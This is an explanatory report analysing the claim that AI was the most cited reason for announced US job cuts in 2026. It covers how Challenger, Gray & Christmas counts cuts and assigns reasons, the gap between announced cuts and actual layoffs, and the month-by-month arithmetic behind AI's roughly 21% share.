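# AI as the most cited reason for US job cuts in 2026

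## What was claimed in October 2026, and the terms needed to read it

In 2026, US employers cited artificial intelligence (AI) more often than any other reason when they announced job cuts. This claim comes from a monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that records the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. News reports often shorten it to "AI is the top cause of layoffs", which is a different claim and much harder to establish. Much of the confusion comes from ordinary words (cut, layoff, reason) that have different meanings in company press releases and government statistics.

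### The claim and its source

The claim circulated on 17 and 18 October 2026 as the analysis of a contributor to *Entrepreneur*, an American business magazine. The claim was that AI was the most cited reason for announced job cuts, at about 21% of the total, and that Americans were filing more applications to start businesses. Searches have not found the article itself, so reports of the same figures are the only guide to it. One of them, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Is Now the Top Reason for Layoffs* (2026), published on 17 October, gave 120,136 job cuts attributed to AI between January and September and a 15% rise in business applications. These applications are requests for a federal employer identification number.

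The job-cut half of the claim comes directly from the Challenger count, a monthly tally of announced job cuts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers pay the firm to help people they are laying off find other work, usually with coaching and job-search advice. The tally is a sideline to that business, and no government agency is involved in it. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reports that the firm counted 573,195 announced cuts through September. Dividing 120,136 by that total gives 21.0%, so whoever first circulated the claim copied the count correctly.

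AI had already become the most cited reason for the year in the report on May's cuts, with 87,714 cuts, according to *AI Is Now The Leading Reason Cited For Layoffs* (2026), a Forbes summary that ChinaTechNews carried on 4 June. By October its lead was no longer growing in every monthly report. 李 (2026) noted in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低*, a detailed article on the September release from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that market and economic conditions were the leading reason in September, even though AI still led for the year.

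"Leading" here means the largest single category. Employers cited AI for 21% of announced cuts and gave some other reason, or none, for nearly four in five. AI's first place also depends partly on how finely the firm divides the other reasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 116,175 cuts for the year under AI and 105,335 under market and economic conditions, with "demand downturn" and "financial loss" listed separately. Adding those two to market and economic conditions gives 117,431, slightly more than AI.

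The percentage also depends on the total, which was unusually small compared with the year before. Employers announced 529,914 cuts in the first eight months of 2026, down from 892,362 in the same months of 2025, when reductions in the federal workforce swelled the count. The same 116,175 cuts would have been 13% of the 2025 total. The gap has persisted. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put announced cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier.

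Skeptical coverage followed within days. On 19 October, a trade publication for personnel managers ran *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026), whose headline contrasted the count with labor data that did not support it. (The figure was the total through July, by then two monthly reports old.) The article also relayed advice from Challenger and from Lightcast, a labor-data company, that an employer citing AI should name the work that AI changes. That test is sensible, and stricter than the one used for the count. *Entrepreneur* itself later published *Stop Using AI as an Excuse for Layoffs* (Domo, 2026), which urged employers to use AI to make their teams more capable instead of smaller.

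### Cuts, layoffs and other departures

An announced job cut is a job that an employer has publicly said it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet. According to a commentary on the Challenger figures from CME Group (2025), which runs futures exchanges, an employer can reach its announced number by closing vacant positions or withdrawing earlier hiring plans, as well as by dismissing people. The cuts may come immediately, later, or never if circumstances change. Some plans take years. For example, Blumenfeld's list of November announcements includes Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

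The stated reason for a job cut is the employer's explanation, as recorded by whoever keeps the count. An AI-attributed cut is an announced job cut whose stated reason is AI. The August table from Challenger, Gray & Christmas has 26 lines, including bankruptcy, a cattle shortage, avian flu and "no reason provided". The lines add up exactly to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason, even if the employer had several in mind.

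A layoff has taken place only when an employer has actually ended someone's job. The official measure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly estimate of layoffs and discharges, based on a survey of a sample of workplaces. It includes people fired for misconduct or poor work, and it does not show whether AI was a factor in any of the job losses.

Announced cuts can diverge from actual layoffs for months, so they are not a reliable count of people losing their jobs. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that announced cuts rose 65% to just over a million in the first ten months of 2025, while actual layoffs stayed largely low, at least through mid-September. A government shutdown then interrupted the official figures.

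Employers can also cut jobs without laying anyone off. Under attrition, people resign or retire and the employer does not replace them. In a buyout, the employer offers money to those who agree to leave. People who leave in either way generally appear in official data as having quit or retired. The Challenger table, however, lists buyouts separately, with 10,419 cuts through August.

A WARN notice is the advance warning of a large layoff that US law requires many employers to file. It is named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. Broadly, the federal law covers employers with at least 100 full-time workers. It requires 60 days' notice if closing a site will cost 50 or more people their jobs, or if a mass layoff at a single site will affect at least 500 people, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce there. Some states, including New York, set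 lower thresholds. A company can therefore lay off many people without filing a federal notice if it spreads the cuts across sites or if they are a small enough share of a large site's workforce.

### One plan in several records

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 full-time staff, 800 at its head office and 200 at a claims center. Software now reads its claim forms, and its managers decide the company can do without 100 jobs. The contents of each record then depend on how the managers eliminate those jobs.

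| What the insurer does | Challenger count | Federal WARN notice | Layoffs and discharges | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 100 cuts, names AI, lays off 100 people at the claims center | 100, under AI | Yes | 100 | 900 |
| Makes the same announcement, lays off 100 people at the head office | 100, under AI | No | 100 | 900 |
| Announces 100 cuts as a "restructuring", lays off 100 people at the claims center | 100, under restructuring | Yes | 100 | 900 |
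| Announces 100 cuts by 2030, names AI, relies on attrition | 100, under AI, in the month of the announcement | No | 0 | 900, by 2030 |
| Announces 100 buyouts and finds 100 takers | 100, probably under buyouts | No | 0 | 900 |
| Announces 100 cuts, names AI; 40 of the jobs are vacant, the rest are at the head office | 100, under AI | No | 60 | 940 |
| Announces 100 cuts, names AI, then drops the plan before filing any notice | 100, under AI | No | 0 | 1,000 |
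| Announces nothing, lays off eight or nine people a month at the head office for a year | Probably 0 | No | 100 | 900 |
| Announces nothing, leaves 100 jobs empty as people go | Probably 0 | No | 0 | 900 |

The column for layoffs and discharges shows what the insurer would report if the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed it. The official figure is an estimate from a sample that leaves out most companies. The table also assumes no hiring elsewhere in the company. If the insurer laid off 100 claims handlers and hired 100 salespeople, it would report 100 layoffs and still have 1,000 staff.

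If the claims center attributes its layoffs to "restructuring" instead of AI, all 100 drop out of the AI total, even though the software did the same work and the same people lost their jobs. An employer can just as easily name AI as the reason for cuts made mainly for other reasons, which is called AI washing. For example, an insurer that has lost its largest client, and would have cut 100 jobs with or without the software, might name AI because it sounds better to investors than a lost client. Challenger would record those cuts the same way as if software had replaced 100 people.

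No row can record jobs that were planned but never created. A growing insurer might have planned to hire 100 more claims handlers, but bought the software instead and stayed at 1,000 staff. AI has then left it with fewer jobs than it would have had, but if the hiring plan was never public, none of these records shows the difference.

### Three questions

The October claim conflates how often employers cite AI as a reason for job cuts, how many jobs AI eliminates, and whether AI lowers total employment. The Challenger count directly measures the first, at least among the announcements the firm picks up. Through September, employers cited AI for 120,136 job cuts in those announcements.

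Measuring how many jobs AI eliminates requires estimating what the same employers would have done without it, and press releases are poor evidence of that. The count could be too high, because of AI washing or because some announced cuts never happen. It could also be too low, because employers give other reasons for cuts, quietly let jobs lapse, or never create jobs they otherwise would have. It is impossible to tell from the tally alone which error is larger.

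News coverage easily shifts from the reason employers give for job cuts to the cause of those cuts. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, which covers the April figures, uses "cause" in its headline, "the leading reason companies cite" in its first sentence and "top driver" in its second. A month later, Revell (2026), in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, wrote of a surge in "AI-driven layoffs" alongside a total of 97,006 cuts. That total counted announced cuts, and employers had named AI as the reason for 38,579 of them.

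Total employment depends on hiring as well as job losses, including at employers that have never mentioned AI. It could rise even if AI eliminated all 120,136 jobs, provided other employers hired enough people. AI could also hold employment down with hardly any layoffs, if employers never advertise jobs they would otherwise have filled. In September 2026 employers added 29,000 jobs, fewer than forecasters expected, and unemployment rose to 4.2%, according to CBS News' *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts*. Energy costs and rising interest rates were also weighing on employers, so the monthly total doesn't show how much of the weakness, if any, was due to AI.

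The small number of AI-attributed cuts makes the separation harder. 李 reported that 197,000 people filed first claims for unemployment benefits in the last full week of September, close to the lowest level since 1969. Even that week brought more new claims than there were AI-attributed cuts in nine months. Even if every one of those cuts had been a real layoff caused by AI, they would be difficult to pick out in the ordinary turnover of the US labor market.

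Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, has been more careful than many of the headlines. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), he called AI "still the reason companies give", and his data support no more than that. He also said that AI was shifting the labor market and "not dismantling it", and pointed to a 25% rise in hiring over the year before. This second claim, about total employment, has weaker support because the firm's hiring figures are also announcements, and employers can drop plans to hire as readily as plans to cut.

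The business applications in the other half of the *Entrepreneur* claim cannot be subtracted from the job cuts, because an application is only a request for a tax number. It may lead to a company with a payroll, to one person working alone, or to nothing. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that applications had topped 500,000 a month for seven months, yet almost none of the founders planned to hire anyone. If a claims handler from the invented insurer loses her job and registers a consulting business the next week, she adds one to each total, but neither total measures how much work she then finds.

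## How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts and assigns reasons

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts by reading what employers, unions, journalists and government agencies publish. For each announcement, its researchers record the number of jobs and assign them to a month, industry, state and reason. The firm's monthly reports don't fully explain this method, so readers have to work out much of it from footnotes, a few cases the firm has explained, and checks on how its tables add up.

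### From announcement to table

According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, the firm's research department uses sources such as public statements and government filings. CME Group says the count is based on state data about mass layoffs, which would include WARN notices. The researchers also read the press, and for one entry in July 2026 they drew on a press release from a nurses' union and an article in Gothamist, a New York news site. The monthly reports don't list the sources the firm checks or explain how it avoids counting jobs twice when, for example, a company announces 1,000 cuts in March and files WARN notices for 300 of them in June.

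Employers often announce a range of job cuts, or a plan that will take years. In such cases, Challenger, Gray & Christmas "records the announced figure", according to a footnote in the August report. A four-year plan would therefore count in full in the month it was announced, even if most of the jobs last until the fourth year. The firm does not explain which end of a range it uses, or how it converts a percentage into a number of jobs. Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030, which gives a range of percentages, presents all three problems.

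The count of job cuts can also include people who leave by choice. In its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted that employers expected some of the cuts to come from workers accepting early retirement or similar offers.

The firm sorts the cuts into 30 industries, apparently by the employer's business, so programmers laid off by a supermarket chain would count toward the retail total. Some companies could fit in either of two industries. The card network Visa, for example, might belong under financial firms or under FinTech (financial technology), which the firm lists separately. Visa announced its cuts in July 2026, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded no FinTech cuts that month, so it must have put Visa in another industry, most likely financial firms.

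Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts in the state where the layoffs occur if the announcement names a location, and otherwise in the state where the company has its headquarters. The firm gave this rule in its report for September 2025, *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August*. The rule can count cuts in a state far from where the affected people work. In 2025 the firm assigned 303,778 cuts to the District of Columbia, nearly as many as the 308,167 it recorded for government nationwide, although most federal employees work outside the capital.

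Foreign jobs are also hard to trace in the count. It covers "U.S.-based employers", many of which have staff abroad, and only the American part of a global cut belongs in a US total. In July 2025, Microsoft said it would lay off about 9,000 people worldwide, HR Dive reported. Challenger recorded 13,037 technology cuts that month, so its figure could include all 9,000 or only those in the US. Its state totals for August 2026 add up exactly to the national total, with no line for jobs abroad. Challenger either removes foreign jobs before filling in the table or counts some of them in the state where the company has its headquarters, but its reports do not show which.

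### One reason for each job

Challenger records only one reason for each job cut, but it could divide the cuts in a single announcement between reasons. If an employer attributed 600 cuts to a plant closing and 400 to AI, Challenger could count each group under its own reason, although its reports contain no worked example of such a split.

Assigning a reason is harder when an employer gives several for the same jobs. Dow, a chemical company, cited both AI and automation for its cuts in January 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). Challenger counts automation separately, but attributed only 1,353 cuts to it through August. Dow's announcement helped bring chemical makers' job cuts to their highest monthly total in almost ten years, so Challenger probably counted most of Dow's cuts under AI.

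The monthly reports contain no rule for choosing among several reasons. The firm's definition of a technological update refers to the "main reason" for the layoffs, which hints at a rule, but its language about AI is looser. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) notes that the bulk of that month's 5,731 FinTech cuts "cited AI in their announcements". Insurers helped push up the AI total in November, and one of them, Allstate, had cited AI only as "a factor", according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). A mention of AI alongside other reasons may therefore sometimes be enough for the firm to attribute cuts to AI.

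The categories also overlap, because some are causes, such as a lost contract or a tariff, and others are actions an employer might take because of AI, such as a closing, a restructuring or a buyout. Challenger defines few of its labels, so the boundaries between them are partly guesswork. In each row of the table below, AI contributes to job cuts at the invented insurer whose software reads its claim forms, but Challenger could reasonably record another reason.

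| Recorded reason | Cuts, January–August 2026 | How the insurer's cuts could end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Market and economic conditions | 105,335 | It blames falling sales and adds that software lets it manage with fewer people |
| Closing | 91,373 | It shuts the claims center because software does most of the work |
| Restructuring | 73,649 | It merges two departments around the new software |
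| Cost-cutting | 35,873 | It announces a savings program, with the software as one part |
| Technological update (automation) | 1,353 | It credits "automation" and never mentions AI |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 12 | It credits a new claims system and only hints at AI |

The firm also adds categories when an unusual reason comes up, which can change the ranking. In August it added "Cattle Shortage", with 2,500 cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed nearly a third of that month's 7,982 food-industry cuts to the meat company Tyson and the shortage, so Tyson appears to be the only employer in the category. A cattle shortage is also a market condition, and if the firm had counted Tyson's cuts under market and economic conditions, that category would have risen from 15,260 to 17,760 and overtaken restructuring, the month's leading reason at 16,173.

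A federal WARN notice must state whether a whole site is closing, but the employer need not explain why it is cutting jobs. The firm's researchers must find most explanations elsewhere or infer them. They recorded 21,918 cuts under "no reason provided" in 2025 but only 1,912 in the first eight months of 2026. The drop could mean that employers now give reasons more often, or that researchers now assign reasons to cuts they would once have left unexplained, but the firm has not said which.

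### What qualifies as AI

The firm gave its clearest account of the AI category in its July 2026 report, which compared two cases. In one, Visa attributed its 7% reduction to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas called this case straightforward and filed the cuts under AI, although an efficiency push could also be classed as cost-cutting and the change Visa described had not yet happened. Evidently, an employer doesn't have to show that AI already does the work for its cuts to be counted under AI.

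In the second, much smaller case, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs in utilization review, which checks whether treatment is necessary and whether insurance should pay for it. Montefiore had adopted software from Datavant. The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance and said the hospital was replacing people with AI, a claim hospital leaders called "misleading". Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using. Challenger classified the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

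It uses that label only when a company gives new technology as the main reason and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. Montefiore fits this definition awkwardly, since the union made the connection to AI and the hospital disputed it. Still, the two cases suggest that the employer's own explanation matters most. The firm did not list the nurses' job cuts under AI despite the union's accusation and a supplier's marketing, but it listed Visa's much larger cut there based on the company's explanation.

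The firm also seems to go by what an employer says about the particular cuts, even if its executives have talked about AI elsewhere. In 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to reduce the number of white-collar jobs at the company. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, it did not explicitly mention AI, CBS News reported. The firm attributed about 7% of the 108,435 cuts announced that month to AI, or fewer than 8,000. Unless more than half of Amazon's cuts were abroad, the firm must have attributed at least some of them to another reason.

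AI can be the stated reason for job cuts even when no software takes over the workers' tasks. Andy Challenger said of April's figures that, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves, it was replacing the money for these roles, according to CME Group. A company that dismisses salespeople to pay for data centers could therefore count. AI can also lead to job cuts by taking away a company's customers. In its account of the AI-related cuts in the firm's tally, Fortune (2024) mentioned the homework-help site Chegg and the programming site Stack Overflow, which cut staff after AI undercut their businesses. Cuts like these could just as well be listed under "demand downturn" or "financial loss".

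### From "technological update" to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had recorded 71,825 AI-attributed cuts. Of these, 54,836 came in 2025, leaving only 16,989 for 2023 and 2024 combined.

In the first half of 2025, employers explicitly attributed only 75 job cuts to AI and about 20,000 to technological updates. Andy Challenger suspected that AI was behind some of those 20,000. According to HR Dive, he said companies were using the term "technological update" more often than they had over the past decade, and some avoided mentioning AI because they "don't want press on it".

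Employers became much more open about AI in the second half of 2025. By the end of September, the firm had counted 17,375 AI-attributed cuts and 20,219 from technological updates that year. October added 31,039 AI-attributed cuts, bringing the total to 48,414, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). The total for technological updates was still 20,219 at the end of December. From January through August 2026, the firm counted only 12 "possibly AI" cuts, all of them the Montefiore nurses.

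Andy Challenger said companies' messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing" AI. He thinks naming AI can win over investors but put off employees and job applicants. If employers now say "AI" where they once said "new technology", part of the rise in AI-attributed cuts reflects only a change in wording.

Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts through November 2026, up 160% from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger figures reported by Human Resources Director. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to both years reduces the increase to about 90%, assuming few such cuts came after August 2026.

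That adjustment counts all 20,219 of the earlier cuts as AI cuts, which is probably too many. In September 2025 Challenger, Gray & Christmas wrote that the technological updates behind them "likely" included AI, but its December table labeled them "possibly AI". In 2026 the firm began listing automation separately, and its reports do not show whether some of the 2025 cuts would now belong in that category. Cuts that employers linked to AI, explicitly or by implication, therefore probably rose by between 90% and 160%.

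### Missing cuts, abandoned plans and large announcements

A count of announcements misses staff reductions that employers don't announce. Johnny Taylor, the head of the Society for Human Resource Management, expected many AI-related cuts to go unannounced. He told Fortune that IBM had been open about its plans and had "got beaten up pretty bad", so other companies had decided to reduce their staff quietly. Many would do so by slowing their hiring. CME Group adds that the count can miss layoffs made in small batches. Both omissions would make the AI total too low.

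On the other hand, the count can include planned cuts that employers never make. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that research on "phantom layoffs" had found some companies announcing cuts that never took place, because share prices often rise on such news. Challenger doesn't appear to remove these plans afterward. Its monthly totals for 2025 are the same in the August 2026 report as in the report for December 2025. An official survey of employers would pick up the difference later, but the Challenger count includes no follow-up check.

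Even when employers carry out their plans, CME Group notes, the count does not separate short-term cuts from long-term ones, or attrition from layoffs. Challenger also does not seasonally adjust its totals, so a rise from one month to the next may only reflect the time of year when employers usually announce more cuts. For that reason, the firm also compares each month with the same month a year earlier.

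A few large announcements can change a month's results. In August 2026, telecommunications companies announced 4,113 cuts, nearly all of them in a single restructuring. Without that announcement, restructuring would have accounted for only about 12,000 cuts, and market and economic conditions would have replaced it as the top reason. In January, lost contracts accounted for 30,784 cuts, nearly three-quarters of the cuts the firm attributed to that reason through August. Cuts attributed to AI have been similarly uneven. Employers announced 57% of 2025's AI-attributed cuts in October, and the AI total for November 2026 was more than 16 times October's. These swings mostly reflect which large employers made announcements, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

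The firm also makes ordinary mistakes and corrects some of them publicly. Its original report for November 2025 compared 11 months of that year with all 12 months of 2024 and put the increase in announced cuts at 54%. The firm corrected the figure to 62% in its report for December.

### What the count does well

Despite these limits, the Challenger count includes details that official figures lack. It breaks down job cuts by state and industry, which CME Group considers an advantage, while the government breaks down weekly claims for unemployment benefits by state but not by industry. The count also shows when employers cite AI. Neither the weekly claims nor the official estimate of layoffs and discharges does this, so the count is more useful for learning how employers explain their cuts.

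Statistical Ideas (2014), a statistics blog by a former trader, praised the firm's systematic collection of company news but warned that the results could mislead readers about the economy as a whole. It also remarked on how effectively the firm marketed its report just before the government's monthly jobs figures. The warning long predates the AI category but still applies, because an accurate record of announcements at large companies can be a poor guide to the whole labor market.

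The annual totals do reflect large shocks. The four highest years since the firm began publishing figures in 1989 are 2020, 2001, 2002 and 2009, all during or just after recessions. The seventh highest is 2025, when the economy was not in recession but the federal government announced very large cuts to its own workforce. A high total may therefore have little to do with the general state of the economy.

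In the firm's July 2026 report, Andy Challenger predicted that companies would choose their words even more carefully as regulations took shape, making AI's effect on jobs "more opaque". If employers stop citing AI, the firm's count of job cuts attributed to AI could fall even while AI replaces more workers.

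## The 2026 figures month by month

The share of announced job cuts that US employers attributed to AI changed sharply from month to month in 2026. In May, they attributed 38,579 cuts to AI, 40% of that month's total. They attributed only 1,265 (3%) to it in October and 20,992 (28%) in November. AI's share for the whole year was about 21%, but its share in each month was either below 10% or above 25%.

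| Month | Announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share of the month | AI's share of the year so far | Leading reason in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% | 7% | Probably contract loss |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,800 | 10% | 8% | A reason other than AI |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,200 | 25% | 13% | AI |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 16% | AI |
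| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 22% | AI |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 23% | AI |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 24% | AI |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 22% | Restructuring |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | 21% | Market and economic conditions |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 20% | Market and economic conditions |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 21% | Market and economic conditions |
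| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 21% | Discussed below |

Most of these numbers come from the firm's monthly reports or from news stories about them. The AI figures for the first three months are estimates, made by multiplying each month's total by AI's rounded share. They add up to about 27,600, close to the exact figure of 27,645, which is the AI total through May minus the AI cuts in April and May. September's figure is the difference between the AI totals through September (120,136) and through August (116,175). The firm reported the August total, and the September total is what remains after subtracting the AI cuts in October and November from those for the year, all as given by Human Resources Director.

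Contract loss was probably the leading reason for job cuts in January, though this is an inference. It accounted for 30,784 cuts that month, restructuring for 20,044 and AI for about 7,600, which leaves roughly 50,000 for all other reasons. Another reason would have needed more than three-fifths of that remainder to exceed contract loss.

The firm's July report describes AI as "cited in 112,713 job cut announcements", but the number refers to jobs, and a single announcement can include thousands of them.

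### A surge in spring and a quiet autumn

US job cuts in January were the highest for that month since 2009, according to *AI Killed Software, Now It's Killing Jobs* (Cingari, 2026), but employers attributed only about one in 14 of them to AI. Even in the technology industry, AI was often not the stated reason. Technology companies announced 11,039 cuts in February, more than twice the number that employers in all industries attributed to AI that month. The technology figure comes from Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*, a page that also carries later news.

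Quarterly figures are steadier than monthly ones because a single large announcement affects them less. AI accounted for 13% of announced cuts in the first quarter, 33% in the second and 14% in the third. The second quarter had 74,098 AI-attributed cuts, more than half of the AI-attributed total through November.

Technology companies, including the payments company Block, drove the spring surge. The industry announced 33,361 cuts in April and 38,242 in May. Its monthly totals then fell, as did the number of cuts attributed to AI. Andy Challenger said in his firm's July report that AI-related cutting "has been limited outside of the Tech sector".

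The pattern changed in September, when technology cuts rose 77% from August to 10,799, 李 reported, but AI-attributed cuts across all industries rose by only about 500. Employers must therefore have given another reason, or none, for at least 6,800 of the technology cuts.

The firm attributed even fewer job cuts to AI in October, 1,265 across the whole country. American Express and other card and payment companies announced cuts that month, but the firm can have counted at most that many of them under AI.

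November's rebound came mostly from outside the technology industry. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts in total, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI came from other industries, where the employers citing AI included Procter & Gamble and Allstate. This is the best evidence in the count that citing AI for job cuts has spread beyond technology, but it comes from one month and a few large employers.

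### The arithmetic of the 21%

The 21% in the October claim is AI's share of announced cuts through September (120,136 of 573,195). Other percentages were in circulation at about the same time, and they were correct for the months they covered:

- 24% through July (112,713 of 477,033)
- 20% through October (121,401 of 617,189)
- 21% through November (142,393 of 692,510)

By the end of July, employers had attributed 23.6% of the year's announced job cuts to AI. From August through October they announced 140,156 cuts and attributed 8,688 of them, about 6%, to AI, which lowered its share for the year to 19.7%. In November AI accounted for 28% of cuts, which raised the share for the year to 20.6%.

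The firm's count of AI-attributed cuts for the year is cumulative, so it never falls. A headline can therefore truthfully report a record total while AI's share is shrinking, as happened in each report from August to October.

### Leading for the year but not for the month

AI was the leading reason for job cuts over the nine months through September, even though it had not led in any month since July. Its spring totals were large enough to keep it first despite two weak months.

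The second most cited reason was market and economic conditions, the category for employers that blame weak sales or the wider economy. It led until the end of April, when CBS News reported 53,058 cuts for it. The running totals for the other months can be calculated by adding and subtracting the monthly figures.

| End of month | AI, year so far | Market and economic conditions, year so far | AI's lead |
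|---|---|---|---|
| April | 49,135 | 53,058 | −3,923 |
| May | 87,714 | 69,645 | 18,069 |
| June | 101,743 | 82,115 | 19,628 |
| July | 112,713 | 90,075 | 22,638 |
| August | 116,175 | 105,335 | 10,840 |

AI's first place in the October claim depended on one exceptional month, May, though AI also led in the four months around it. CME Group lists 16,587 cuts under economic conditions for May, less than half of AI's 38,579. Without May, market and economic conditions lead AI through August by 88,748 cuts to 77,596.

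AI's lead was shrinking well before the claim circulated. It halved in August, when employers attributed 15,260 cuts to market and economic conditions and 3,462 to AI.

### Whether AI still led after November

AI was probably no longer the most cited reason for the year's job cuts by the end of November. Employers attributed 105,335 cuts to market and economic conditions through August and another 25,107 in November, a total of 130,442 without September and October. They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI over all eleven months. AI therefore still leads only if employers attributed fewer than 11,951 cuts to market and economic conditions in September and October combined.

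That would be surprisingly low, at less than 14% of the 87,275 cuts announced in those two months. Market and economic conditions were the leading reason in both months, and they accounted for 7,960 cuts even in July, when they were not the leading reason and the total was much smaller. Two more months at July's level would have brought the category to 146,362, nearly 4,000 ahead of AI.

Until the exact figures for September and October settle the question, it is safe to say only that AI was the most cited reason for US job cuts through September, not for 2026 as a whole.

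EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) also reports similar figures for the two reasons. It describes a November poll of 1,000 managers at US companies with more than 100 employees, run for the website ResumeTemplates.com. Asked about cuts planned for early 2027, 43% cited weaker sales or a downturn and 41% cited AI or automation. The managers could choose several reasons, whereas the Challenger count allows only one for each job.

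### More AI-attributed cuts, and a smaller total

AI's share of announced cuts was more than four times as high in 2026 as in 2025. Through November 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts to AI, or 4.7%. A year later, they attributed 142,393 of 692,510, or 20.6%. The share rose because employers cited AI for more cuts and announced far fewer cuts overall.

Combining each year's AI count with each year's total separates the two causes.

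| | With the 2025 total | With the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 AI count | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| 2026 AI count | 12.2% | 20.6% |

If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the higher AI count would have raised the share to only about 12%. The smaller total alone would have raised it to about 8%. These increases, of 7.5 and 3.2 percentage points, add up to less than the actual rise of 15.9 points because each extra AI-attributed cut adds more to the share when the total is smaller.

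AI's share of job cuts rose by a factor of 4.40. The number of cuts attributed to AI grew by a factor of 2.60, and the smaller total raised the share by a further factor of 1.69 (2.60 × 1.69 ≈ 4.40). Measured by logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, the higher AI count explains about 65% of the increase and the smaller total about 35%. Quoting the jump from 5% to 21% as the growth of AI layoffs therefore exaggerates that growth considerably.

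Job cuts not attributed to AI, including those with no stated reason, fell by 51%, from 1,116,127 to 550,117, a steeper drop than in the total.

### Why the total fell

Employers announced 478,311 fewer cuts through November than in the same months of 2025, and lower government cuts account for about 59% of the difference. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) led deep reductions in the federal workforce. The firm linked 293,753 announced cuts to DOGE that year, a quarter of the total through November, according to CME Group. Government cuts fell 92% in 2026, to 23,794, Blumenfeld reported.

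Retail and warehousing account for most of the rest. Cuts in each industry fell 77%, or by roughly 70,000. Together with government, the two industries make up nearly nine-tenths of the net decline.

February, March and October account for about 94% of the decline in announced job cuts between 2025 and 2026. Employers announced 447,257 cuts in February and March 2025, at the height of the federal reductions, compared with 108,927 in the same months of 2026. October 2025 was also unusually heavy, with 153,074 cuts compared with 43,994 a year later.

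Removing government from both years tests whether the federal cuts alone explain the rise in AI's share. Without government, announced cuts still fell by about 22%, from roughly 863,000 to 668,716, and AI's share rose from about 6% to 21%, assuming that no government employer cited AI. The federal cuts lowered AI's 2025 share but barely affect its 2026 share.

The 2026 total was not unusually low compared with other recent years. Employers announced 686,860 cuts in the first 11 months of 2023 and 722,566 in the same months of 2024. The 2026 AI count would still be 19.7% of the 2024 total. The 12% figure shows how much the AI share depends on the total used, but it is based on the total for 2025, an exceptional year.

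AI's 142,393 cuts in 2026 would have put it far behind DOGE in 2025. It would also have trailed market and economic conditions, which accounted for 208,227 cuts by the end of September 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI became the most cited reason in 2026 partly because those two reasons accounted for fewer cuts than the year before.

### Compared with 2023 to 2025

AI accounted for 1.1% of announced cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined (16,989 of about 1.48 million) and 4.5% in 2025. Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026) noted that AI-attributed cuts in the first five months of 2026 had passed the combined total for the previous two years. The 87,714 cuts through May also exceeded the 71,825 recorded from 2023 through 2025. By the end of November, two-thirds of all AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count dated from 2026.

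The growth in AI-attributed cuts from 2025 to 2026 depends heavily on the month when the comparison ends. Through September, the 2026 count was nearly seven times that of the year before (120,136 against 17,375). Through October, it was only 2.5 times as high (121,401 against 48,414), because employers had attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025 and only 1,265 in October 2026.

AI-attributed job cuts trended downward from August to October 2026, even compared with a year earlier. Employers attributed 5,226 cuts to AI in September and October 2026, down 86% from 38,039 in the same two months of 2025. The trend reversed in November, when employers attributed more than three times as many cuts to AI as in November 2025.

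December is unlikely to change the full-year comparison much unless there is another very large announcement. Employers attributed only 142 cuts to AI in December 2025. Even if they attributed none in December 2026, the AI count for the year would be about 2.6 times the 2025 total.

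## Block and other technology companies in the first half of 2026

On 26 February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive gave AI as the reason. Block owns Square, which processes card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, which consumers use for payments and loans. It has since reported results for three quarters, so readers can compare its explanation with what happened next. The cuts attributed to AI from March to May are harder to examine because Challenger, Gray & Christmas rarely names the employers included in its totals.

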